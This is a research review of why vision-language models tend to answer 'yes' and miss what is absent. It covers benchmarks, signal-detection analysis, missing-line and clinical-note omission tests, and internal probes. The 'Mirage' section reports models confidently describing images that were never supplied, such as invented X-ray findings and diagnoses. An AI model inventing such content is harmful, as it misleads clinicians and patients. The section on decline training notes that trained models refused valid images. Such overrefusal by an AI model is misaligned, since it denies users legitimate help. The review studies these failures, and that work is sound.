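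The 36 people who took a similar test were right 86.6% of the time. The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks, because the people only had to judge whether one named action was absent, while the models had to choose from eleven options.

A general reluctance to choose "None" doesn't explain the low scores. When Abdullah and colleagues gave Ovis2.5-9B ordinary UCF101 clips and replaced the correct option with "None", it chose "None" 78.7% of the time, so it usually does reject the listed actions when none of them is correct. Accuracy on the new clips also rose sharply when they replaced the suggested action in the options with a random one. A separate test asked whether the suggested action was taking place. Models wrongly answered "yes" more often for clips where they had chosen that action from the eleven options than for clips where they had chosen a random wrong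 one, usually by 20 to 60 percentage points. The setting seems to count as evidence for the action, as a dining table did for a chair in early captioning models.

### Where the yes-bias comes from

The usual explanation is that models are trained on too many questions whose answer is "yes". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, blame the large question-and-answer set used to train LLaVA, where most examples are affirmative. But Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, describe earlier references to imbalanced training data as tentative.

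Xiao and colleagues happened to test the opposite imbalance. They trained InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate correct answers, either only to questions with a false detail or to a mixture of those and questions whose details were all true. After training on the mixture, the model's accuracy on POPE with corrected labels was 92.2%, close to the 91.5% it scored before this training. After training only on questions with a false detail, its accuracy fell to 69.1%. The model had probably come to lean strongly towards "no", since always answering "no" would score about 57%, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which kind of error increased. This is good evidence that an imbalance in training can create a bias, though it doesn't show that LLaVA's bias arose this way.

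Chan and colleagues propose a different cause, which concerns how LLaVA distributes its attention. They divide the input into the image, the user's question and the "system" part, which is everything before the image, including a marker for the start of the text. Earlier studies found that this part often receives over 70% of the attention, although its tokens carry little information. Chan and colleagues took all the attention away from it in the last eight of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had:

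new share of image = image + system × image / (image + question)

If the system part had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, redistributing the system part's share proportionally would give the image 67% and the question 33%. On HallusionBench, a collection of questions about illusions, charts and similar images, this redistribution cut the share of "yes" answers from 89.8% to 59.6%, though "yes" is correct for only 42.2% of the questions. The share of "yes" answers also fell on all the other benchmarks. Removing the system attention without redistributing it had almost no effect.

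This is causal evidence that late attention contributes to the bias in this model, but it counts against the view that the model attends too little to the image. Giving all the freed attention to the question lowered the share of "yes" answers on HallusionBench to 39.1%, while giving it all to the image lowered the share only to 65.8%. The effect is also specific to some models. It was inconsistent in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and in Qwen2-VL the intervention never raised accuracy by more than 0.5%.

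### What fewer false affirmations cost

Chan and colleagues report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Both error rates can be calculated from these two figures if all the remaining answers were "no". The table shows the error rates before and after the researchers redistributed the attention.

| Benchmark | False affirmations | False negations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 88% → 55% | 8% → 35% | 0.2 → 0.3 |
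| NaturalBench | 75% → 51% | 4% → 17% | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Winoground | 92% → 67% | 1% → 17% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 84% → 73% | 0.4% → 1.5% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| BEAF | 20% → 8% | 8% → 19% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| MME | 13% → 6% | 29% → 48% | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| POPE, adversarial | 26% → 10% | 10% → 19% | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| POPE, random | 9% → 3% | 10% → 19% | 2.6 → 2.7 |

On every benchmark, false affirmations fell and false negations rose, while d′ hardly changed. Accuracy improved on most of them because LLaVA had been so biased towards "yes" that shifting it towards "no" removed more errors than it added. On MME, where the model was already slightly biased towards "no", accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. If the intervention gave the model access to finer detail, as Chan and colleagues suggest, d′ should have risen clearly, but it did so at most on the adversarial version of POPE.

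Two of their other results also fit a change of criterion. The intervention barely changed accuracy on questions with the options A and B (from 68.9% to 69.3%). When they asked whether a picture of a pizza with strawberries showed a normal scene, the intervention changed the answer from "yes" to "no", but the explanation called the topping untypical both with and without it.

The side effects of training are harder to determine. Wadhawan and colleagues trained several models on 30,000 pairs of correct and subtly wrong answers, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" among the yes-or-no questions. Despite this balance, the trained models answered "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, where the original models had favoured "yes". This was clearest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. That model's score on POPE only rose from 86.0 to 86.3, which is compatible with wrong "no" answers replacing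 wrong "yes" answers. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift to better perception, and the model's NaturalBench score did rise from 14.9 to 18.2.

Xiao and colleagues trained models to prefer correct answers to both true and false questions. InternVL-3.5-14B improved from 47.0% to 71.2% on relations in their benchmark, and from 91.8% to 93.6% on POPE with corrected labels. They score questions in pairs so that a model can't succeed by always answering "no", but a change in how readily a model says "yes" can still raise a paired score. In the attention experiment, the share of NaturalBench pairs with both answers right rose from 21.6% to 34.6%, although d′ fell slightly. Separate error rates for present and absent details would show how much of the gain from training is better discrimination. Methods that change how a model chooses its words without retraining it show the same trade-off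 between the two errors.

### Current models lean in both directions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, measured d′ and c for 19 models released up to July 2026. Each model labelled 198 portraits, one at a time, as real or AI-made. With "AI" as the target to detect, c ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 68% of the real photographs AI-made, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which recognised only 9% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. For people who had judged the same portraits, c was close to 0 at every age.

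The two best models leaned in opposite directions.

| | "AI" for AI-made portraits | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower | 3.13 | +0.44 | 92.8% |

Claude Fable 5 separated real from artificial portraits at least as well, but scored 4 points lower because it leaned more strongly towards one answer. Since z(1) is infinite, the calculation adds half a case to each count before computing the rates. Changing the labelled example portraits in the prompt also affected the answers. About a quarter of them changed at least once across six runs, partly because some models vary from run to run anyway.

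The models in this test chose between "REAL" and "AI", so a negative c means a readiness to call a portrait artificial, not a bias towards the word "yes". A model with that readiness could still be slow to report a crack in a weld. The bias towards yes persists in yes-or-no questions about animals, at least among open models. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models pairs of wildlife photographs and asked whether both showed the same individual. The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18, meaning they leaned towards yes, and it became more negative as the pairs got harder.

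## Noticing that something has been left out

The questions in POPE and similar tests name an object, so the model knows what to look for. Checking whether a contract is complete is harder, because the checker isn't told which clause might be missing. They have to compare the contract with an earlier copy, or with what such contracts normally contain. A model may overlook a gap that the earlier copy would reveal, or fill the gap with what it expects to find.

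### Finding missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of comparison with a copy. They showed models a document, then the same document with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for a list of the missing lines. The 4,302 items are poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. A short conventional program could solve all of them.

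The score is F1, which penalises both missed gaps and false reports:

F1 = 2 × missing lines correctly named / (lines named + lines missing)

A model that repeats a whole 100-line poem lists all ten missing lines, but its F1 is 2 × 10 / (100 + 10), or 18%. The table shows results for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Code changes | Number sequences | Poems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 30.9% | 95.4% | 87.3% | 71.2% |
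| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 40.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 23.1% | 29.5% | 38.7% | 30.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3% | 21.9% | 4.9% | 14.7% |

No model exceeded 40% on code changes, and 71.2% was the best average.

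For comparison, Fu and colleagues also inserted lines from Harry Potter rather than removing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick found the inserted lines with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code. On missing lines, the same three models averaged 45.5% in poems and 32.0% in code. These results probably exaggerate the difference between additions and omissions, because a reader can spot a line about Harry Potter in a poem or a program without looking at the original. Inserting lines from similar poems would have forced the models to compare the two versions.

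Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that several missing lines in a row are easier because the model can recite them in one go. The scoring also accounts for part of the drop. A model that finds every missing line but adds five false reports has an F1 of 95% when 50 lines are missing and 67% when five are.

Two of the three tasks are now close to solved. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write new implementations of published benchmarks from machine-readable descriptions. Scores on the new version of AbsenceBench were about 98.6% for poems and 100% for number sequences, but only 23.4% or 44.7% for code changes, depending on the prompt. The new version may differ from the original in detail, and there is no official score to check these results against, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still heads the leaderboard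 on the project's website (AbsenceBench, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*).

The low scores on code seem to come from false reports of missing lines rather than overlooked gaps. In the rerun, the model named between 13 and 26 lines per item, when an average of 3.8 were missing. Even if it found every missing line, its F1 could be at most 45% with 13 lines named (2 × 3.8 / 16.8) and 26% with 26. Assuming that the longer lists go with the lower score, the actual scores are just below these limits, so the model found nearly all the missing lines but also reported many that were present as missing, which makes its errors false negations. The 2025 results include only F1, so they don't show whether the older models made the same errors.

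### Whether attention can find a gap

Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism causes the difficulty, because it can attend only to tokens in the text and a deleted line has none. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores helped less. Across both markers, the average relative improvement was 35.7%.

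The marker provides a key, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader, whether or not it uses attention. Even with every gap in the code marked, Claude scored only 64.9%, so much of the difficulty with code must come from something other than locating gaps.

Attention can in principle register that something is missing, as a small example shows. Suppose an attention head takes one line of a poem and searches a recitation for its copy. The copy gets a score of 6, a similar line 5, the opening token of the prompt 2 and an unrelated line 0. Softmax turns these scores into the following weights.

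| Lines in the recitation | Copy | Similar line | Unrelated lines | Opening token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy and two unrelated lines | 97.7% | – | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Two unrelated lines | – | – | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| A similar line and an unrelated line | – | 94.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

The attention weights have to add up to 1, so when the copy is gone, most of the attention moves to the opening token. If a matching line adds a "found" signal to the head's output and the other tokens add nothing, the signal drops from 0.98 to 0. Later layers can use this drop as evidence that the line is missing, even though no key represents the gap. This fails in the last row, where a similar line attracts almost as much attention as the copy would have, so the copy seems to be present. Code contains many similar lines, which could hide some gaps, but this wouldn't produce the long lists of false reports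 in the rerun.

Real attention heads respond to absence in roughly this way. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such behaviour in GPT-2 Small. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes the word "English", but "Montreal" suppresses it, so the prediction depends partly on Montreal being absent. They found rules of this type in more than a quarter of the features they examined in the first layer. But each rule covers one particular word that the model learned about in training, whereas the missing line in AbsenceBench differs in every document.

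The order of the two documents is probably a bigger obstacle. In these language models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The complete poem comes first, so the model processes its lines before there is any recitation to search. When the model later processes the recitation, it can match each line to its source in the poem, but a missing line has no position from which to start a search. Only when the model begins to write can it take a line of the poem and look for the copy. This supports a weaker version of the explanation by Fu and colleagues, in which attention can detect a missing line but something has to prompt the search.

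Reasoning lets a model do this systematically. It can copy out the original one line at a time and search the recitation for each line. Reasoning models typically produced several times as much text as the document contained (5.7 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the document. This would explain how a model with an ordinary attention mechanism can reach 96% on number sequences.

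Claude also reached 91.4% on those sequences without reasoning, so there must be another way to detect omissions. The model may notice a jump. If two adjacent lines in the recitation were not adjacent in the original, something between them is missing, and the model can attend to both lines. In some number sequences, the jump is clear even without the original. For example, a sequence that rises by 4 and contains "117, 125" must be missing 121. Reasoning doesn't guarantee success either, as DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.5%. All these models use some form of attention, but their scores range from below 30% to 96%, and scores have since reached 100%, which is evidence against a fixed limit of the architecture.

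A better test of the explanation would put the incomplete document first, so that the model could check each line of the original against the earlier copy. Fu and colleagues moved only the instructions. Putting them after the documents lowered Claude's score on poems from 78.8% to 66.1% in a version of the test with varied omission rates. Some of the comparison therefore seems to happen while the model is processing the documents, provided the instructions come first.

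### Omissions in a summary

Most real omissions can't be found by comparing two texts line by line. AI scribes turn the transcript of a medical consultation into a much shorter clinical note, and a second model, the judge, often checks the result. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They removed one fact from each of 293 notes and added or altered something in each of 202 others. Each note had a correct counterpart.

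The eight judge designs used the same model with different instructions and answer formats. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note lower than its twin in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

In practice a judge has no correct twin to compare a note with. The design that caught the most omissions found 42.3% of them but also flagged 32.1% of the complete notes, a d′ of about 0.3. The design that did best in the comparison with twins caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%, a d′ of about 0.1. The choice of instructions and format considerably changed how readily the judges flagged notes but hardly improved their ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

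Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check. They got better results when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so they seem to distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates correspond to only three and seven of 112 notes.

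Each fact on the list gives the model something definite to search for, as the rewritten line does in a reasoning model. With the single prompt, the model also needed space to write out the list. It correctly ranked 54.6% of a held-out set of omission pairs without reasoning and 66.9% with it.

The list also has to match what the note should contain. One simple version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, since a good note leaves out much of what people say. Deciding which facts matter is also difficult. Without written criteria, two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed little more than they would by chance.

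Even the better of the two methods misses almost two thirds of the omissions. Both have particular trouble when a fact is removed from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the conclusion refers to an examination finding that is no longer recorded. Fox and colleagues also work for a company that evaluates AI systems, and they tested their own methods. They do include evidence from an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors, so people apparently don't miss omissions more often than other mistakes.

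### Parts that should be there

Viewers usually notice that something is missing from a photograph by comparing it with what they know things look like. This knowledge can reveal a gap, since an aeroplane without engines looks odd, but it can also lead them to fill in the missing part. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs, such as an aeroplane's engines or the drain holes of a sink. Each question named the part to look for, and the models could answer that it was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

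All ten models reported the part in 93% to 98% of the original photographs. In the edited ones, they correctly chose "not visible" only 44% to 75% of the time. The table shows five of the models. For d′ and c, both "visible" answers count as a "yes".

| Model | Part reported in original | Edited: clearly visible | Edited: hard to see | Edited: not visible | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 2.3 | −0.5 |
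| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 2.0 | −1.1 |

All the models lean towards reporting that the part is present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest accuracy on the edited photographs, but by this calculation its d′ is the third highest of the ten. With the same d′ and no lean, it would be right about 84% of the time on both sets. This figure is approximate because it depends on only two errors in the original photographs.

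Claude's low score also depends on counting "hard to see" as wrong. That answer is a false affirmation, because it claims that the part is there. But the test has no option for "I can't tell", so an unsure model may choose "hard to see" as the closest answer. Claude chose it for 39.8% of the edited photographs and called the part clearly visible less often than any other model. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more accurate, said "clearly visible" about half the time, and that error is more misleading to someone relying on the answer.

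Guo and colleagues then added a simulated message from an object detector reporting that it had not detected the part. Accuracy rose by an average of about 10 percentage points when the message came before the model's answer, and by about 8 points when it came after a first answer and the model had to answer again. Qwen 3.5 Plus improved much more in the second case, from 48.3% to 73.7%. Guo and colleagues interpret the limited gains as a sign that the models are deeply convinced that the part is there.

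The message's wording allows a less dramatic explanation. It reported no detection "with low confidence", by which Guo and colleagues meant low confidence that the part was present. A model could equally take it to mean that the detector was unsure of its result. Real detectors are also unreliable enough to justify doubt. At its default setting, OWLv2 failed to detect the part in 52.6% of the original photographs and 83.8% of the edited ones, so "not detected" multiplies the odds that the part is missing by only 1.6 (0.838 / 0.526). The simulated detector was always right, but a model can't learn that from one photograph.

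Tools for cropping images and adjusting contrast raised accuracy by at most 5 points for the three models that Guo and colleagues tested. One model cropped an image to an aeroplane's tail. The crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped the stabiliser out. This resembles the case of the waiter who may be blocking the view of a laptop, but here the alternative explanation was wrong, and the model could have checked it by looking at the whole photograph again.

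More reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. GPT-5.2 was right 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% with the most, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its wrong answers became less definite, with "hard to see" rising from 10 photographs to 26. Fine-tuning on easier examples also didn't carry over. NegAwareQwen, a model trained to notice missing parts in AI-generated images, scored only 42.5%.

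With 118 photographs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance, but the order of the models in the middle could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues picked the photographs by hand and describe the set as a stress test, so the results show that current expectations can override what is visible, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

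Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% on RH-Bench, an existing hallucination test, and 70.3% on the test by Guo and colleagues. They suggest that models make more errors when expectations are stronger, and an aeroplane without engines is far less plausible than a bathroom without a toothbrush. But the tests also differ in their images and questions, which may explain some of the gap. Comparing parts that are almost always present with parts that are often missing, in the same kind of photograph, would isolate the effect of expectation.

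### Images that were never supplied

The whole image can also be missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching any images. They call a response a mirage if the model describes the missing image without expressing doubt. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people.

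Some mirages are reports that nothing is wrong. When asked about abnormal findings on a chest X-ray it had never received, GPT-5 described clear lungs and concluded there was "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality". Such an answer looks just like a correct report on a healthy patient.

The questions make this more likely because they are all worded as if an image exists, much as the "what" questions of Xiao and colleagues were worded as if a false detail were true. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more common, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat applications than through the API, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought back the high mirage rates. So the models can sometimes detect that an image is missing, but text indicating that one is present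 easily overrides this.

In medical cases, the invented findings tended to be serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of image, 200 times each, without attaching any. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often, and heart attacks and melanomas came up frequently. The prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease.

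Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without their images. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Much of a benchmark score can therefore come from the text of the questions, but lucky guesses inflate the percentage. On MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues describe as having four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores reduces this to 45%. The instructions for most of these benchmarks required an answer, so the scores don't show that the models took the missing images to be present.

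Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy in most categories. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model works differently when it behaves as if it has an image, and picks up patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but a request to guess might instead make the model put less effort into its answer.

A mirage could also occur when there is an image, if the model ignores it and answers from the question. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for this inside two open models. They removed the image and labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if the model still gave nearly the same answer, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer. They then paired mirage-like answers with non-mirage-like answers to slightly different wordings of the same question. A linear probe on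 single answers classified 72% correctly for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the difference between two paired answers reached 92% and 77%, but someone using the model would normally have only one answer.

The labels are uncertain too. If a model guesses "no fracture" without the X-ray and gives the same answer after examining it properly, the second answer is still labeled mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some mirages are based purely on the wording of the question and others on an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They haven't tested this hypothesis by intervening in the models' activations.

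Training may explain why models so rarely object to a missing image. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ordinary training never teaches a model how to respond when the image is blank or unrelated to the question, so it answers as if it had inferred the image from the text. The paper's two-stage method first trains the model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. Across ten base models, the full method cut the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones involved wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's scan. However, the training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer when the image was valid.

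## Internal signals of absence that do not reach the answer

When a model says that a missing object is present, its internal states may lack the information that the object is absent, or they may contain that information without the answer reflecting it. In the first case the model needs better vision, but in the second it could be enough to change how the model turns its internal states into answers. Several groups have looked for this information inside models that answer wrongly, usually by comparing a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. Higher probe accuracy is not enough to show that the model has detected the absence, because the probe may be relying on the wording of the question rather than the image.

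### Neurons that respond to unsupported words

The mismatch signal described at the start comes from Kim and colleagues, who found it using 600 pairs of images, such as a dog in a meadow and a dog on a bed. Each image has a true question and a false one, with a word taken from the other image. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 95.2% of the true questions correctly but only 48.0% of the false ones. It also answered 88.6% of open questions correctly, such as "What is the dog lying on?", so it usually recognised details such as the meadow.

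To find neurons that respond to the mismatch, the researchers recorded each neuron's activation at the word that differs, such as "meadow" or "bed". They sorted the activations into bins and compared words that the image supports with words that it doesn't. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of supported and unsupported words in bin *k*, a neuron's score is

*S* = 1 − BC = 1 − Σₖ √(*p*ₖ*q*ₖ)

BC, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron responds weakly to 80% of supported words and strongly to the other 20%, and does the reverse for unsupported words. BC is then √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, and *S* is 0.2. The highest scores were in the middle layers.

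Kim and colleagues then either silenced the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of nine middle layers (about 0.26% of all neurons) or doubled their activations. The table also includes d′ and c, calculated from the accuracies.

| Intervention | True questions | False questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% | 1.61 | −0.86 |
| 900 high-scoring neurons silenced | 96.0% | 41.5% | 1.54 | −0.98 |
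| 900 random neurons silenced | 95.2% | 48.5% | 1.62 | −0.85 |
| 900 high-scoring neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% | 1.67 | −0.82 |
| 900 random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% | 1.60 | −0.86 |

Silencing the high-scoring neurons lowered accuracy on false questions by 6.5 percentage points. The change in the criterion c would have lowered it by 5 points with d′ held at 1.61, so about three quarters of the drop comes from a stronger lean towards "yes". Doubling the neurons gained 2.5 points, roughly half of which comes from the change in c. The changes in d′ are 0.06 and 0.07, smaller than the sampling error of about 0.1 on each d′, but they are more reliable than that suggests because the same questions were used throughout. The researchers also seem to have selected the neurons on the same questions they used to measure the effect, which gives these neurons an advantage over random ones.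 The neurons probably influence the answer slightly, mainly by changing how readily the model says "yes".

The scores also don't show whether the neurons respond the same way when the model wrongly says "yes", because Kim and colleagues calculated them only from questions the model answered correctly. Every unsupported word therefore came from a case where the model went on to say "no".

Their detector, a linear classifier trained on the high-scoring neurons' activations, provides better evidence on this point. It replaces the model's answer with "no" if it finds an unsupported word in the question and with "yes" otherwise. It got 77.5% of the false questions right, compared with the model's 48.0%, so it must have detected the mismatch in many cases that the model got wrong. The table shows error rates for the model's own answers and for the detector, with d′ calculated from them.

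| Model and test | False affirmations | False negations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, paired images | 52.0% → 22.5% | 4.8% → 10.5% | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, paired images | 27.3% → 13.3% | 12.7% → 12.4% | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, paired images | 13.3% → 13.3% | 19.7% → 17.5% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, adversarial POPE | 31.2% → 8.5% | 9.3% → 21.8% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, adversarial POPE | 10.9% → 5.5% | 15.4% → 23.5% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
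| Gemma 3 12B, adversarial POPE | 20.7% → 10.1% | 14.9% → 22.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

On the paired images, which resemble the detector's training data, the detector separates true from false questions clearly better than LLaVA and Qwen2-VL do. So these two models contain information that their answers don't use. The detector has almost no advantage over Gemma 3, the newest of the three models. On POPE, the detector mostly trades false affirmations for false negations, though some of the apparent false negations are label errors. On R-Bench, which tests relations between objects, LLaVA's d′ fell slightly with the detector, from about 1.4 to 1.3.

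### Saying yes to an absent lamp

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a more extreme case with the same version of LLaVA. The author asked the model yes-or-no questions about 39 photographs, each time naming an object that wasn't there, such as a lamp. The model said "yes" all 39 times. It also said "yes" every time the object was there, so its answers gave no information about whether the object was present.

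To see what the model had registered, the author used the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens skips all the layers after the one it reads, whereas the Jacobian lens applies a matrix, *J*, that approximates what those layers usually do:

*J*(layer ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*)

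word probabilities = softmax[*W* · norm(*J* *h*)]

Here *h* is the vector at a given layer and position, *W* is the final matrix, and norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output. The derivative measures how a small change in a middle-layer vector would change the final vector at the same position or a later one. Anthropic averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to keep only effects that hold across many contexts. A word scores highly if the middle-layer vector generally makes the model more likely to produce that word, either at that position or later. In its basic form, the lens covers only words that are single tokens.

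The author applied the lens to the positions that hold the image and ranked the object's name among the 32,000 tokens in LLaVA's vocabulary. A low rank means the word is easy to read.

| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the photograph | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The two lenses give the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on the new method. Naming an absent object made it easier to read, probably because the question came before the image, so the image positions could attend to the word "lamp".

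When asked "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", LLaVA was right 38 of 39 times with the options in one order and 37 of 39 in the other. In two of its three errors, it answered "Dalmatian" for a dog. The author concludes that the model contains the correct signal but that its tendency to answer "yes" overrides it.

This is right about the evidence for the dog, but a model can choose "dog" over "lamp" without representing the lamp as absent. Suppose the evidence is 5 for the dog and 2 for the lamp, and the model says "yes" to anything above 1. It says "yes" when asked about the lamp alone, because 2 is more than 1, and "dog" when asked to choose, because 5 is more than 2. Nothing in either calculation represents "no lamp", and the same rule would choose "dog" in a photograph of a dog in front of a lamp. The low readability of "lamp" is also only a lack of evidence for its presence.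 A more informative test would use photographs that contain both objects or neither, and include "both" and "neither" among the options.

The forced-choice result shows how much sensitivity the criterion can mask. In signal detection theory, an observer who compares two options without favouring either is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z. Being right in 75 of 78 cases corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. With that sensitivity and no bias towards yes or no, LLaVA would have answered about 89% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but it got 50%.

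The model's lean toward answering yes was surprisingly strong in the lamp experiment, where it denied none of the absent objects. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, the same model correctly denied 88.6% of the absent objects in the random version of POPE. The position of the question, its wording or the choice of photographs may explain the difference, but the post doesn't vary them separately. Because the experiment used 39 photographs and a model from 2023, it is better evidence that such a failure can occur than that it is typical.

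The author also swapped the strengths of the "dog" and "cat" directions in LLaVA's internal states. When the swap was somewhat stronger than a full exchange, LLaVA described a Dalmatian as "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Swapping the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength changed nothing. So the model uses the readable content when it describes an image. A similar test for absence would weaken the "lamp" direction and check whether the answer to the yes-or-no question changes from "yes" to "no".

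### False premises about film clips

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in models that process video and sound together. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips of one to five minutes, each with two questions about something visible and two about something audible. In each pair, one question has a true premise and the other changes one detail to make the premise false. For one clip, the visual question with a true premise is what colour dress a woman in a doorway is wearing when a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The false version changes the shirt to blue. Models choose from four colours, an option stating that a visual detail in the question is incorrect, and another stating that an audio detail is incorrect.

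The table shows results for some of the nine models. The last two columns give the share of false premises for which the model chose the right objection.

| Model | True premise, visual | True premise, audio | False premise, visual | False premise, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 71.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 69.0% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 66.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
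| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 46.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 53.8% | 94.0% | 48.6% |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and at most 6.6% of the false audio premises. Four never chose the audio objection when it was the last option. When the researchers shuffled the options, these four chose it correctly in 1.7% to 15.9% of cases.

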